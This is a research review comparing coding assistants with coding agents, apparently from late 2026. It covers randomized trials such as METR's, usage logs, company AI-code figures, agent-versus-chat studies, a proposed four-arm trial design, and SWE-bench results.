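### Better attitudes without a measured rise in output

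The trial in *Dear Diary* shows that opinions of a tool can change a lot without a measurable change in work. It took place at a large software company whose developers work on more than a billion lines of code, some of it 35 years old. The researchers randomly assigned developers who had not used Copilot either to start using it for three weeks or to continue without it. After removing people who broke the rules or didn't complete the surveys, they had 35 in the Copilot group and 29 in the control group.

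On a five-point scale, the Copilot group's agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their rating of the tools' usefulness rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly. The company's records showed no significant effect on the number of pull requests, the amount of code changed or the time spent in the editor.

The three-week trial is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. A quarter of the original control group admitted trying AI tools, and a quarter of the original Copilot group never used them. Several participants also had little coding to do during the trial, including one who wrote in the diary, "Catching up on emails, no coding". Cui and colleagues followed 1,746 Microsoft developers for eight months, and their estimate still had a standard error of 13 points, so a three-week trial with a few dozen people could easily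 miss a rise of 26%.

The trial is more useful as a warning about surveys. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found that positive results were more common for developers' opinions than for objective measures. They counted 187 measures of productivity or something related to it. Individual studies typically used about five, which makes their results hard to compare or combine. But in the web server experiment, participants guessed on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect.

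### Whether the code is harder to change later

If developers save time by accepting code that is hard to maintain, someone else may have to spend extra time on it later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, using AI tools from late 2024.

In the first phase, 76 people added a search filter to a small, deliberately messy recipe website. The median time was 30.7% shorter for those who worked with AI, but this is poor evidence about tools without agency. The comparison was not randomized, because the researchers let people who preferred AI use it and chose the other group from everyone else. About two-thirds of those assigned to each group never submitted a valid solution. Most of the AI users worked with Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, but one described letting Cline, an agent, do most of the work.

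The second phase was randomized. Another 75 people each received one of the finished programs, written either with or without AI, and added a further filter without using AI themselves. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Times varied so much within each group that the two groups largely overlapped. A randomly chosen person working on AI-assisted code would be faster than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 54% of the time.

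The trial found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to change, but it couldn't rule out a moderate problem. In a separate analysis of code by people who used AI habitually, Borg and colleagues estimated that the next developer changed it 12% faster, with a range from 45% faster to 32% slower. One small addition to a small program is also weak evidence about a system that dozens of people will change over ten years.

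### Stronger models in the same kind of tool

All of these models were weak by late-2026 standards. According to Michels and colleagues, the original Codex model solved 28.8% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval test on its first attempt. By mid-2026, leading models solved at least 95%. The trials therefore show that completion and similar tools brought a real but moderate gain even with weak models, but not how useful a 2026 model would be if it could only complete code or answer questions.

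No published trial appears to have given developers a current model in a completion or chat interface and prevented it from acting. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, from May 2026, still described the main productivity studies as covering only completion and conversational tools, and those tools used older models. As models improved, developers and researchers turned to agents, so hardly anyone tested the newer models in completion or chat tools.

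The closest experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compares older models with one another. It gave 243 people, 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest had code completion or chat from models of different strengths. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in.

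People without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on each task. The weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, didn't make people faster, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 saved them 78 seconds. Chat users were clearly faster with the larger version of CodeLlama than with the smaller one, by about 23%, but the gains from better models seemed to level off after that. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama on HumanEval, but its users were only 8% faster, with an interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. People using the stronger GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5, though the GPT-4o group was added later, without random assignment.

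Gwern's economic argument predicts this levelling off, since a better model doesn't shorten the person's own share of the work. But it could also have more mundane explanations. The tasks took only about six minutes, which left a stronger model little room to show its advantage, and most groups had only 25 to 35 people. Many participants also complained that the model lacked context, which a better model can't fix if nobody tells it what the task is.

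In this experiment, people using the same model were about as fast with completion as with chat, but they rated chat much more helpful.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a more recent trial of chat, also found little time saved. It tested developers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library, and those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster on average than those without one. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a test of understanding afterwards, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). The paper came out in January 2026, so it too predates that year's models.

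A 2026 model might still make tools without agency much more useful than these trials suggest. Completion has limited room for improvement because it mainly speeds up writing code. Chat can also help developers find faults, plan changes and understand old code, which take up much of the rest of their time. A trial that timed only code writing would miss most of that benefit.

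## Usage records of how much work completion and chat did

The randomized trials covered a few thousand developers. Usage records cover far more people doing their everyday work, but usually without a comparison group. They are good evidence of how much code people took from the tools but weaker evidence of how much work that saved.

### How many suggestions developers accepted

Completion leaves a detailed record because the editor can log every suggestion and whether the developer accepts it. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) used GitHub's logs for 2,047 people who had tried Copilot's free preview and answered a survey about it. Over four weeks in early 2022, Copilot showed the average user 1,872 suggestions. The user accepted 504 (27%), and 241 of those were still unchanged ten minutes later.

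In each hour of use, people accepted an average of about six suggestions, totaling 335 characters. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at five characters a word, would need about 100 seconds to type that much. Code is slower to type than prose, and the logs count an hour as active even if the developer programmed for only part of it, but the saving in keystrokes was still small. If Copilot made these people much faster, it must have done so mostly by reducing the time they spent thinking or searching.

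Most later records give similar acceptance rates. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) found that 934,533 Copilot users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions. A review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), reports 33% at the company ZoomInfo and about 30% at Accenture. The rate was 22% among the 70 developers in *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024), but below 5% when they wrote Java. The highest figure, 65.9%, comes from *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), which studied a tool for writing instructions that set up servers. It falls to 49.1% without the suggestions that users later deleted or heavily rewrote.

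Dohmke, who worked at GitHub, and his co-authors treat acceptance as a measure of productivity. They rely partly on Ziegler and colleagues, who found that people with higher acceptance rates felt more productive. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rates accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that a company could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other, so that developers would accept twice as often without being any better off.

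The acceptance rate also doesn't reflect how long the suggestions are or how often they appear. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that developers at Meta accepted 22% of an internal tool's suggestions, but these made up only 8% of the characters they entered. Google's tool, described in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022), had an acceptance rate of 25–34% and supplied just over 3% of the code, according to InfoQ (2022). Two years later, Google's acceptance rate was only a little higher, at 37%, but AI supplied 50% of the characters, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites' summary of *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024).

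### Company figures for AI-written code

Google has published more figures than most companies on the share of its code written with AI, including several from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, since 2024. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* report the later figures.

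| Date | Share from AI | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Just over 3% | Code from accepted completions |
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters written |
| October 2024 | 25% | New code |
| April 2025 | About 30% | New code |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code, by then with agents |

Google's two figures probably measure different things, because its engineers almost certainly didn't halve their use of AI between June and October 2024. If a developer types 500 characters, accepts 500 from completion and pastes in 1,000 from elsewhere, AI supplied 50% of the characters she typed or accepted, but 25% of all the new code. Meta left large pastes out of its 8%, and its share would have been lower with them included. The difference between Google's figures may have another cause, but leaving out pastes can double the share without any change in how people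 work.

The last figure also doesn't show how much work completion and chat did, because Pichai described the work in 2026 as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. The autumn 2025 figure may include agents too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20–30% of the code in some of the company's projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Google and Microsoft both sell AI coding tools and have an interest in announcing high numbers.

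### Why a share of code overstates the share of work

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends a fifth of that, or eight hours, typing code. If completion supplies 30% of the characters and costs her no time at all, it saves 2.4 hours:

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6% of the week

She could then do the same work in 37.6 hours, or about 6% more work in 40 hours. If she also spends 1.4 hours reading and correcting suggestions, she saves only one hour, or 2.5% of the week. In either case, a company could truthfully report that AI wrote 30% of its code.

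The figure of one fifth is an assumption and probably too high, because the 21% of working time that Butler and colleagues cited covers all coding, both thinking about the code and typing it.

A suggestion can also save a developer more than typing, such as an hour of reading about an unfamiliar library. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that "Coding is not typing", and that a rough template may help more than a correct but obvious line. Google's 2022 figures may be an example. Completion supplied only about 3% of the code, but Google found that it cut coding iteration time, roughly the time between one test run and the next, by 6% compared with a control group. That 6% applies to coding, not to the whole working week.

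The calculation fails for agents, because they also search the project and run the tests. An agent that writes 30% of the code may have done much more of the surrounding work than a completion tool that writes the same share.

### AI-written functions on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) estimated AI's share from the code itself. The study examined Python functions that about 160,000 developers in six countries added to public GitHub projects between 2019 and 2024.

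To recognise AI-written code, the researchers collected functions that people had certainly written, most of them from 2018, before capable AI models existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from the description. They then trained a program, called a classifier, to tell the originals from the AI versions. Given one function of each kind, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots.

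By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of American developers' Python functions. The share was 23–24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. Because the data end just before coding agents became common, nearly all of this code probably came from completion and chat. The classifier behind these estimates doesn't distinguish between the two, but AI's share rose sharply after Copilot's launch and again after ChatGPT's.

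The researchers then compared each American developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use, after allowing for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. The 2025 preprint had estimated a smaller rise, 2.4%, for a similar level of use, 30.1%.

A rise of 3.6% is close to what we would expect from the example of the 40-hour week. It may be too low, because the classifier's mistakes make heavy and light users look more alike than they are. When the researchers averaged several experiments and scaled the results to the same level of AI use, they got a rise of 6.0–15.7%. The estimate could also be too high if developers turn to AI in quarters when they have more code to write anyway. Commits are a crude measure of output, since someone who uses AI to write twice as much code per commit would show no gain. The study didn't measure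 the quality of the code.

Experienced developers accounted for the whole increase. At 29% AI use, senior developers made 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users. The trials had suggested, but not established, that juniors gained most.

Developers who accept more AI suggestions aren't necessarily more productive. Dohmke and colleagues found that the least active fifth of developers accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%, and concluded that less experienced people benefited more. Daniotti and colleagues' results also suggest that less experienced people take more code from AI. But only their study measured output as well, and the researchers couldn't detect any benefit for early-career developers.

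### What developers did with completion

For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 people, most of them from universities, use Copilot on tasks such as building a chat program. They found two kinds of use, which they called acceleration and exploration.

In acceleration, the developer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. One participant typed the beginning of a command to send a message and immediately accepted Copilot's suggestion for the rest. People could judge short suggestions at a glance, but long ones broke their concentration. One rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, saying "Oh God, no." Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because its suggestions distracted them.

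In exploration, the developer isn't sure how to proceed. Someone new to a charting library might describe the chart in a comment, open a panel with up to ten suggestions, copy the most promising one and run it to see whether the chart looks right. Several participants used Copilot this way instead of searching Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But one participant made less progress than anyone else on the same task, and admitted relying on Copilot too much instead of giving it smaller pieces of the work.

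Character counts are a reasonable measure of Copilot's benefit in acceleration, where it mainly saves typing, but a poor one in exploration, where one line can replace a long search. Exploration is also closer to what Karnofsky had in mind, because the tool proposes several options and the person chooses one to try.

Trying out and checking suggestions takes time, however. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers doing short tasks with Copilot. The programmers then watched the recordings and labelled what they were doing at each moment. They spent 22.4% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. All the activities that Copilot created, including waiting for suggestions, writing prompts and editing the results, took up 51.5% of the time.

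Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion first and checked it afterwards, perhaps because they wanted to see the next few lines too. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Acceptance rates therefore include some code that the developer hasn't yet decided to keep.

Mozannar and colleagues had no group working without Copilot, so they couldn't tell whether checking the suggestions took more time than the suggestions saved. Seventeen of the 21 participants thought they had finished faster. The tasks took only about 12 minutes on average, and 11 participants had never used Copilot, so experienced users might spend less time checking. An agent could do some of the checking itself, but the developer would then have a larger change to review at once, so she might not save time overall.

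### Coding in chat and with an agent

Anthropic (2025) compared how people used its chat assistant, Claude.ai, and its agent, Claude Code. The company used its model Claude to classify 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025. It separated "automation", where the AI does the task, from "augmentation", where it helps a person to do or understand something.

| Type of interaction | Claude.ai | Claude Code |
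|---|---|---|
| The user delegates the task with little further involvement | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| The AI does the task with feedback, such as error messages from the user | 21.3% | 35.8% |
| All automation | 49% | 79% |
| All augmentation | 51% | 21% |

People therefore delegated work in about half of their coding chats. In about a fifth of the chats, the work depended on feedback, which could be as simple as an error message the user pasted in. These users did by hand what the harness does for an agent. That supports Karnofsky's claim that a person can collect the information a tool needs. It also suggests that agents could save effort, but Anthropic didn't measure how long the pasting took.

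The two products attracted different people and tasks, so the gap of 30 percentage points doesn't measure what agency adds. Work for startups made up 33% of Claude Code conversations, nearly 20 points more than on Claude.ai. The sample left out Claude.ai's business plans, and Anthropic thinks it probably contained many early adopters. Anthropic counted conversations regardless of how much work each involved, and didn't study whether people used the code or whether it was good.

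People can also delegate a lot without an agent. Anthropic's September 2025 report, which covered all kinds of tasks, found that 77% of use by businesses that connected their own software to Claude was automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. That software may just send the model a document and store the reply.

### The gap in the records of chat

Developers used chat widely, but researchers and companies measured it less than completion. Software development made up more than a third of all activity on Claude in September 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) had adopted Copilot, which by then included chat. But a licence doesn't show whether people used completion, chat, both or neither.

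Chat is hard to measure because users often copy its output and paste it elsewhere. A chat provider can see the code its model wrote but not whether the user kept it. A company that leaves large pastes out of its figures, as Meta did, misses much of the code that came from chat. A classifier like Daniotti and colleagues' can detect this code but can't distinguish it from code that came from completion.

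Much of the help that chat gives isn't code. Anthropic (2026) found that chat sessions produced more explanations than Claude Code sessions. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* covers 1,110 comments from Google engineers, who were asked in the third quarter of 2025 how AI had affected their work. The four main uses in the comments were looking for information and writing, reviewing and testing code.

The low figures for tools without agency are therefore mostly for completion, or include only the code that a tool produced. If the web shop's developer asks a chatbot why the voucher applied twice and uses the explanation to write a one-line correction herself, the chatbot may have saved her an afternoon even though it produced none of the code.

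## Controlled studies that put agents against assistants

Usage records can't show how the same developers would have done with a different kind of tool. To find out, researchers have to give people an assistant for some of the work and an agent for the rest, or assign some people to each tool. Very few studies have done this, and in all of them the tools differed in more than agency.

### Copilot against OpenHands

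Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in April and May 2025. They recruited 20 students, three-quarters of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. All used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent. Each person spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order, working on the same type of task both times.

Some participants had to collect and analyse data from the web, such as records of at least 50 home sales in a Hawaiian town. Others had to add a feature to an existing Python project or fix a bug in one. The researchers adapted the tasks from benchmarks and picked ones that agents had failed to solve alone, so a person's help was likely to matter.

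| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

With 20 participants, the success rates correspond to 5 correct solutions versus 12. If the tools were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

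People who succeeded with OpenHands spent half as much of their own time on the task as with Copilot, but the agent worked for another 15 minutes, so the whole job took slightly longer. The time saved is valuable only if the developer has something else to do while the agent works. Nobody in this study did, and one participant complained, "im just kind of sitting there".

The effort figures cover only correct solutions, so Copilot's average comes from about five people. They were probably the strongest programmers or had the easiest tasks, so the agent's saving on equally hard tasks could be larger than the table shows. But the researchers counted participants' time with OpenHands only while the agent was idle, which leaves out any attention people gave to watching it work.

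Nobody solved either of the data analysis tasks with Copilot, but some people did with OpenHands. Participants also agreed strongly that the agent let them do things they couldn't have done with earlier tools. These results don't establish that some work needs an agent, because people had only 40 minutes. One participant spent about eight of them getting the right version of Python and its libraries to run, which OpenHands did by itself. With a whole day, many of those who failed with Copilot might have succeeded. The results do support the claim that agents save effort, and they show how this can help people finish more work when time is short.

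It is less clear how much of the gain came from agency. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Copilot users could choose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini for chat instead. Chen and colleagues considered these models similarly capable, but a weaker choice would have made Copilot look worse. OpenHands could also browse the web and look through the project's files, whereas several Copilot users said they had to supply more detail themselves. Copilot's chat panel already had an agent mode, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret, although people in the Copilot condition still ran their code by hand. Three of the four authors worked for All Hands AI, the company that makes OpenHands.

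### Students who finished more and understood less

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, avoided the problem of unequal models by using GPT-4.1 for both the agent and the chatbot. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one or the other and gave them 50 minutes to build a web game like noughts and crosses, but with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Students with the agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner.

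Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own programs without being able to look at them, apart from short extracts in the questions.

| What the question tested | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names used in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Telling their code from an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Explaining what a piece of code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

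Guessing would score 50% on the second type of question, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. But they predicted the effects of a change about as well as chatbot users did.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help them. Those who had previously used the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent had left its users with better code to build on but a poorer understanding of it, and that these two effects cancelled out.

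The trial is much weaker evidence about agency than its two labels suggest, because the researchers restricted the chatbot so that students would have to write their own code. The chatbot couldn't see the students' files, and the researchers instructed it to explain syntax, give examples of only a few lines, and refuse to debug code that students pasted in. Five students tried to get it to break these rules, and another called it "totally useless". An ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4.1 could have attempted the whole game, whose main file was only about 125 lines long for agent users, and the student could have pasted the result into the editor. The agent, an open-source program called Aider, mostly proposed edits for the student to accept or reject, so its agency was modest. The trial mainly compared having a model write the code with writing it oneself, so the gap between the groups overstates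 what agency added, probably by a lot.

Loss of understanding also occurs with assistants. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed an experiment with 55 students. Those who used ChatGPT scored 89% on programming tasks, compared with 69% for the others, but the ChatGPT users remembered less of the code immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's trial of a chat assistant also found weaker understanding among people who had AI help.

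Supervision may affect understanding more than the type of tool does. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the six who let edits through automatically averaged 62% on the questions, and the seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78%. But those seven already knew more about web programming, and even they understood less than the average chatbot user.

### METR's slowdown and the illusion of speed

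The best-known trial from the period when agents arrived compared using AI with not using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers for METR. The developers worked on large, well-known open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

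The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the tasks were defined before this decision, developers with AI couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into several. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools or none, and mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they couldn't even use code completion.

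Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers' time predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.

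Some developers said working with AI took less effort. If they mistook easier work for faster work, that would explain part of the illusion and fit the OpenHands results, where people saved effort but not total time. But Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence for this explanation. They thought it more likely that AI struggled with such large projects and lacked the unwritten knowledge these developers had built up over years. They also said that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might gain a lot.

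The trial can't show whether agents are better or worse than assistants, because the developers freely mixed Cursor's completion, chat and agent features. As *Agentic Much?* points out, they also used the agent interactively, so the slowdown doesn't measure how well an agent works unattended. Becker and colleagues mention early tests in which autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of such tasks right, but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules.

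### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they considered the trial's results unreliable.

| Trial and developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
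|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

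Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves her 15% of her time overall. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial because she dreads doing them by hand, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

Other problems affected the measurements. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of those tasks. People using agents also struggled to say how long a task had taken because they often did other work while the agent ran. Timing a single task can therefore miss the benefit that the OpenHands study suggested agents have, or even count the agent's working time as time lost.

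METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. METR seems right about the direction of the bias, given what participants said about their choices. But its confidence rests partly on conversations with developers, and its first trial had shown how unreliable their impressions can be. Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove a large benefit either, since many people in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down, and they may have done so because they enjoyed it more.

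Even perfect data would not have isolated the value of agents, because METR asked developers to give up AI altogether rather than to use chat in place of an agent. Some of the developers who refused might have agreed to use chat.

### How much faster people feel in 2026

Reported gains have grown since the first trial. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier illusion, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

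A speedup can differ from the gain in value even if nobody misjudges either, because people change what they do when some tasks become quicker. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they now choose, and the gain in the total value of their work. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her twenty hours without it. She was twenty times as fast, but if she would never have spent more than two hours on a dashboard, the agent's help was worth at most one hour of her time. Her average speedup on the tasks she now chooses would therefore greatly exaggerate the agent's value to her.

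Counting only her old tasks has the opposite fault, because it gives the agent no credit for the dashboard. METR's first trial mostly measured speed on work developers already wanted to do, so it could have missed some of the benefit of new tasks.

Records of agents at work don't remove the uncertainty. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had actually spent. The researcher called these figures a soft upper limit and thought the true gain was substantially lower. The comparison was again with having no AI, so even an accurate figure would include any time a chat assistant could have saved.

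### Near misses in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have varied an agent's autonomy while keeping the model fixed. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that comparisons in studies of agents' pull requests mix differences between models, tools and people, so those studies don't isolate the effect of autonomy.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the largest recent trial. In March 2026, 400 social scientists who had not adopted a coding agent before were randomly given two months of free access to Claude Code. People in the control group could still use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with Claude Code. The trial therefore comes closer than METR's to comparing agents with assistants. After six months, researchers who had received Claude Code had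 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

Like the OpenHands study, this one suggests that agents lead people to take on more work. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, and some people in the control group may have started using agents on their own. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, didn't hold the model fixed across the two groups.

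METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did the reverse and varied the model. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was only a pilot, but if a better model can nearly double people's speed on the same task, a study that pairs agents with newer models could easily attribute to agency a gain that came from the model.

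Two smaller experiments offer parts of a better design. *CentaurEval* (2025) had 45 skilled programmers each do two tasks alone and two with Copilot, and also had agents attempt the tasks without people, so it could measure what the person and the AI each contributed. But the programmers could use Copilot freely, and no group was limited to chat. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) gave 16 developers the same agent and three tasks, and changed one feature of the interface for half of them. Researchers could use that approach to vary how often an agent has to ask for approval, though they would need far more than 16 people to detect a moderate effect.

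Observing how much freedom developers already give their agents isn't enough to show how autonomy affects results. *Agentic Much?* describes a study of 19 developers using Cursor, in which those who delegated a whole task to the agent succeeded less often than those who split it up. That could mean that less autonomy works better, or that developers who know how to split up a task are better programmers. In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy people granted varied much more between developers than between activities, so comparing high and low autonomy in everyday work largely means comparing different people.

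### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would give everyone the same current model, with the same access to the project, and vary only what the model is allowed to do.

| Arm | What the model may do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Read the project and suggest changes | Applies the changes, runs the tests and pastes in the results |
| Chat with automatic results | The same, and it receives the test results automatically | Applies the changes and decides what to try next |
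| Supervised agent | Search, edit and run code | Approves every action |
| Unattended agent | The same, without asking | Reviews the finished pull request |

Comparing the two chat arms would show how much time people spend relaying test results. The supervised agent would add agency, and the unattended agent would add autonomy. If chat with automatic results took no more of the developer's time than the unattended agent did, Karnofsky's view of tools would look right for programming. If most of the time savings appeared only once people stopped approving each step, Gwern's view would look right instead.

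Developers should list their tasks before random assignment, as they did for METR, but someone else should choose which tasks enter the trial so that nobody can hold back those that suit agents. Fewer people would probably refuse to take part, since every arm includes a capable model, though some might still object to giving up their agents. Each developer would also need other work while the model is busy. The main measure would be minutes of human attention per accepted change, including review and later repairs. The researchers should also record total time and have reviewers judge the code without knowing which arm it came from. Weeks later, they should test whether developers can still explain and extend the code.

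If its tasks varied as much as those in METR's first trial, a four-arm trial would need roughly 540 tasks in each arm, or nearly 2,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in time between any two arms. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay would come to about $650,000, a large sum for a university team but a small one for a company that sells agents.

Fixed tasks can't show whether agents lead people to take on worthwhile new work. To find out, researchers would have to assign each developer to one arm for several months, let them choose their own tasks, and ask the people who use the software what the results were worth. They would also need to publish the model and harness versions, the dates and the full records of each attempt. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), which assessed how published studies describe their coding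 tools, found only five that gave the dates of their experiments. Without such details, nobody could repeat the four arms with a newer model to see whether leaving an agent alone becomes more valuable as models make fewer mistakes.

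## Benchmarks that run the same model with and without an agent loop

Benchmarks let researchers run one model on the same tasks with and without an agent loop, which they have rarely managed to do with human users. The best-known benchmark for this is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests with tests that check whether a code change resolves them.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that had been merged into the main code, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then kept only the tasks where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294.

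For each task, the system receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix. It must return a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The researchers apply the patch and run tests that the system hasn't seen. Some tests check that the reported problem is fixed, and others, a median of 51 per task, check that older features still work. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the original fixes changed about 33 lines on average.

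Only the patch affects the score, whether the model produces it in a single reply or after fifty searches, so researchers can hold the model fixed and vary the method. No person takes part with any method, so the scores measure how often a system finds the fix alone, not how much work it would save a developer. A chat user who knows the project could point the model to the right file or notice a bad fix. Because all the methods run without such a user, comparing them tests agency and provides little evidence about autonomy.

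Most later studies use one of two subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that people checked for problems such as unclear descriptions.

### From a single reply to a loop

Jimenez and colleagues first tested models without an agent loop. A search program picked the files whose words best matched the issue, and the model had to write the patch from those files in one reply. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The search program often picked the wrong files, but Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when it was given exactly the files that the original fix had changed. Many replies failed because of errors in the patch format, and only 43% of the patches Claude 2 wrote with the search program could be applied to the code.

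In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) then put models in a loop with commands for searching, viewing and editing files and for running code. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo improved from 1.31% to 12.47% on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, they also tested an agent with only an ordinary command line.

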